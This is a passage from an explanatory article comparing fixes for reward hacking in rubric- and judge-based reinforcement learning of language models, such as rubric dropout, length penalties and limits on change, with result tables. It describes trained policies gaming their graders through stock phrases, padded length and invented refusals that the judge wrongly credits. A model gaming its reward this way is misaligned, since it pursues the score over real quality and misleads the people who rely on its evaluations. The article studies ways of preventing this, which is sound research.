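Yang, Guo and colleagues leave each prompt's criteria unchanged but ignore a random share of them at each training step, usually 30 or 50 per cent, and always keep at least three. Their method scores all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the score when that criterion is ignored.

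The fever rubric shows how this can weaken compensation. Under the full rubric, the reply with all four tips beats the one with the danger signs by 6 points to 5. If the method keeps three of the six criteria at random, it keeps the danger-signs criterion half the time. The reply with the danger signs wins in those cases and loses in the rest. In a group of only these two replies, GRPO would favor each one equally often, so dropout would remove the incentive to leave out the danger signs without creating an incentive to include them.

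The researchers offer a more general explanation. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout leaves the average advantage of an answer unchanged apart from its scale, but adds noise with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where *f* is the probability of dropping a criterion, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $\delta_k$ is the difference between this answer's verdict on it and the group's average verdict. The noise is greatest when an answer's lead depends on a single heavy criterion, and least when the answer does somewhat better on many. Yang, Guo and colleagues treat this as an intuition, which they have not established as the cause. It also has an awkward implication, because the formula cannot distinguish a criterion that the policy is gaming from one that matters most. The researchers mention exempting some criteria from dropout as a possible extension.

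GPT-4o-mini graded the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the reference judge. The table gives the reference judge's average scores on HealthBench's hardest questions and on ResearchQA for training steps 400 to 600, after gaming had begun.

| Domain and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
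| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are too small to be sure of, because almost every figure comes from a single run and results can differ considerably between runs. The only setting run twice, the 4B medical model with 50 per cent dropout, averaged 23.1 the second time, about the same as without dropout. The science gains with the 8B model are more convincing, at 6 to 7 points.

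Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The 8B science policy lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. With dropout, the training grader still gave credit that the reference judge rejected on about 30 per cent of all criteria, compared with 37 per cent without it. The difference between the policies persisted when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two passes through the data.

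Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and the method drops each with probability one half, it drops both only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises the chance of dropping both to one half. It improved the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain, again with the 4B medical model, comes from comparing the later of two runs for each method. Comparing the earlier runs would have given a loss of 1.1 points.

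Dropout is the easiest of these corrections to implement, since it takes one extra line of code and no extra grading. But too much dropout lowers performance. At 60 per cent, the medical score was slightly lower than in the run without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what makes an answer good. Dropout also cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

### Shorter answers, new weights and a limit on change

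Developers might also try to correct a long-winded policy by shortening its answers, giving important criteria more weight, or penalising it for moving away from the original model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested all three repairs on the 4B medical policy. The penalty grows as the policy's word probabilities diverge from the original model's, and a coefficient β sets its strength.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
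|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Separate scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| With half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| With new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| With a moderate penalty for change (β = 0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| With a strong penalty for change (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a moderate penalty for change (β = 0.01) | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

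The shorter limit and the new weights, which tripled the value of critical criteria, barely changed appropriateness. Length also did not fully explain the difference between ProRubric and separate scoring. When both policies had to answer within 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in 83 per cent of the medical pairs where it chose a winner.

The dropout experiments also tested a more elaborate scheme, which gave more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differed. Its reference score was 27.0, slightly below the unrepaired run's 28.2, but the gap is smaller than the difference between the researchers' two repeated runs, and they used a simplified version of the published scheme. They suspect that such weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

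The strong penalty for change restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to where it started. Coverage rose by only 1.8 points over the untrained model, compared with 5.5 points without the penalty. The moderate penalty reduced what the policy learned without stopping the gaming.

In the last row of the table, however, ProRubric with the moderate penalty kept appropriateness within about six points of the untrained model and still gained 3.9 points of coverage. A limit on change may therefore be useful once the reward is better, even though it cannot make up for a bad one.

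### Correcting a holistic judge

A holistic judge has no criterion to rewrite. Developers can adjust its scores, change its instructions, combine it with other judges or retrain it.

Length is the easiest bias to adjust for, because a program can measure it. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, reports both an ordinary win rate and one that controls for length. Yang, Zhang and colleagues give both for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table also includes ChasingTail, an earlier method that refines criteria before training.

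| Rubrics used in training | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| ChasingTail | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% |

The length adjustment changes which method comes first and removes more than half of the apparent gain from both, which suggests that the judge was rewarding longer answers as well as better ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that, by 2026, evaluations of leading models on HealthBench had begun to penalise longer answers too.

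Developers have to adjust the training reward to affect what the policy learns, because adjusting a benchmark changes only the measurement. The runs with a rubric reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already had a length penalty, but it began at 4,096 tokens and rose to half a point at 8,192. The medical policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, probably around 3,000 tokens, so a typical answer could grow to almost four times the untrained model's length without being penalized. A penalty that starts at the first word would close this gap, but it would also discourage the fuller answers that some questions need, and it would not prevent tricks that have little to do with length, such as inventing a rule.

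A new instruction for the judge takes even less work to add, and it applies to every prompt at once. But the instructions that Liu and colleagues added against score-seeking answers did not prevent gaming under continued training. An instruction can describe a trick, but the judge must still detect it after the policy has adapted it to win points.

Combining several judges helps if their weaknesses differ. Developers can average the scores of several preference models, or average the models' weights into a single model. Both approaches require training additional models, and averaging scores also means running them all. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which preference models trained on the same data made the same errors on unfamiliar answers, which averaging cannot correct. Bai and colleagues drew principles at random, which resembles rubric dropout in that no single standard decides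 every comparison. Their policies still learned stock phrases of comfort when trained for too long, presumably because such phrases did well under many of the principles.

Retraining the judge is the most far-reaching correction, because it can change how the judge treats a whole class of answers. But Liu and colleagues trained their judges on a stronger model's scores of ordinary answers, and did not update them as the policies changed.

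Developers could repeat the retraining with the policy's latest answers. In that experiment, training a reasoning judge took roughly a tenth to a fifth as much computing time as one full policy run, including the machines that hosted the judge. Reliable labels would be harder to obtain. The stronger model had accepted the invented refusals, so a new judge trained on its scores would have learned to reward them. People would have had to label those answers, and Li and colleagues describe regularly collecting fresh human feedback as costly and slow.

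### Local and general corrections

Rubric repairs are precise but narrow. The ban on Python code covers only a request for a sports broadcast, one of about 9,000 training prompts that each have their own rubric. If the model that wrote the rubrics tends to leave out a line against invented facts, thousands of them may lack it. RubricArmor and CARE automate the editing, but neither can tell when a rubric is complete. RubricArmor stops when its attacks no longer lead to accepted repairs, which may mean that the rubric is sound or that the attacker can't find the remaining flaws.

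A local edit to a rubric is easier to check, though, because developers can regrade old answers with the revised rubric and see which verdicts changed and whether any good answer lost points. Retraining a holistic judge may change every score slightly, with no written reason for any of the changes.

General corrections also affect prompts that nobody has examined. Kundu and colleagues avoided evasive replies across many subjects by adding human comparisons for helpfulness, without listing the questions that the policy had evaded. But mistakes spread just as widely, so a length penalty that suits medical emergencies will also shorten a research survey, and a judge retrained to distrust refusals may mark down justified ones.

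Developers can also write a general correction into a rubric. When the researchers added the criterion for a direct, relevant answer to ProRubric's groups, appropriateness rose from 36.8 to 43.1 without reducing coverage. The criterion had the same wording for every prompt and was scored separately, so developers could see when it was too harsh. The policy still scored 11 points below the untrained model, and its answers averaged 9,200 characters.
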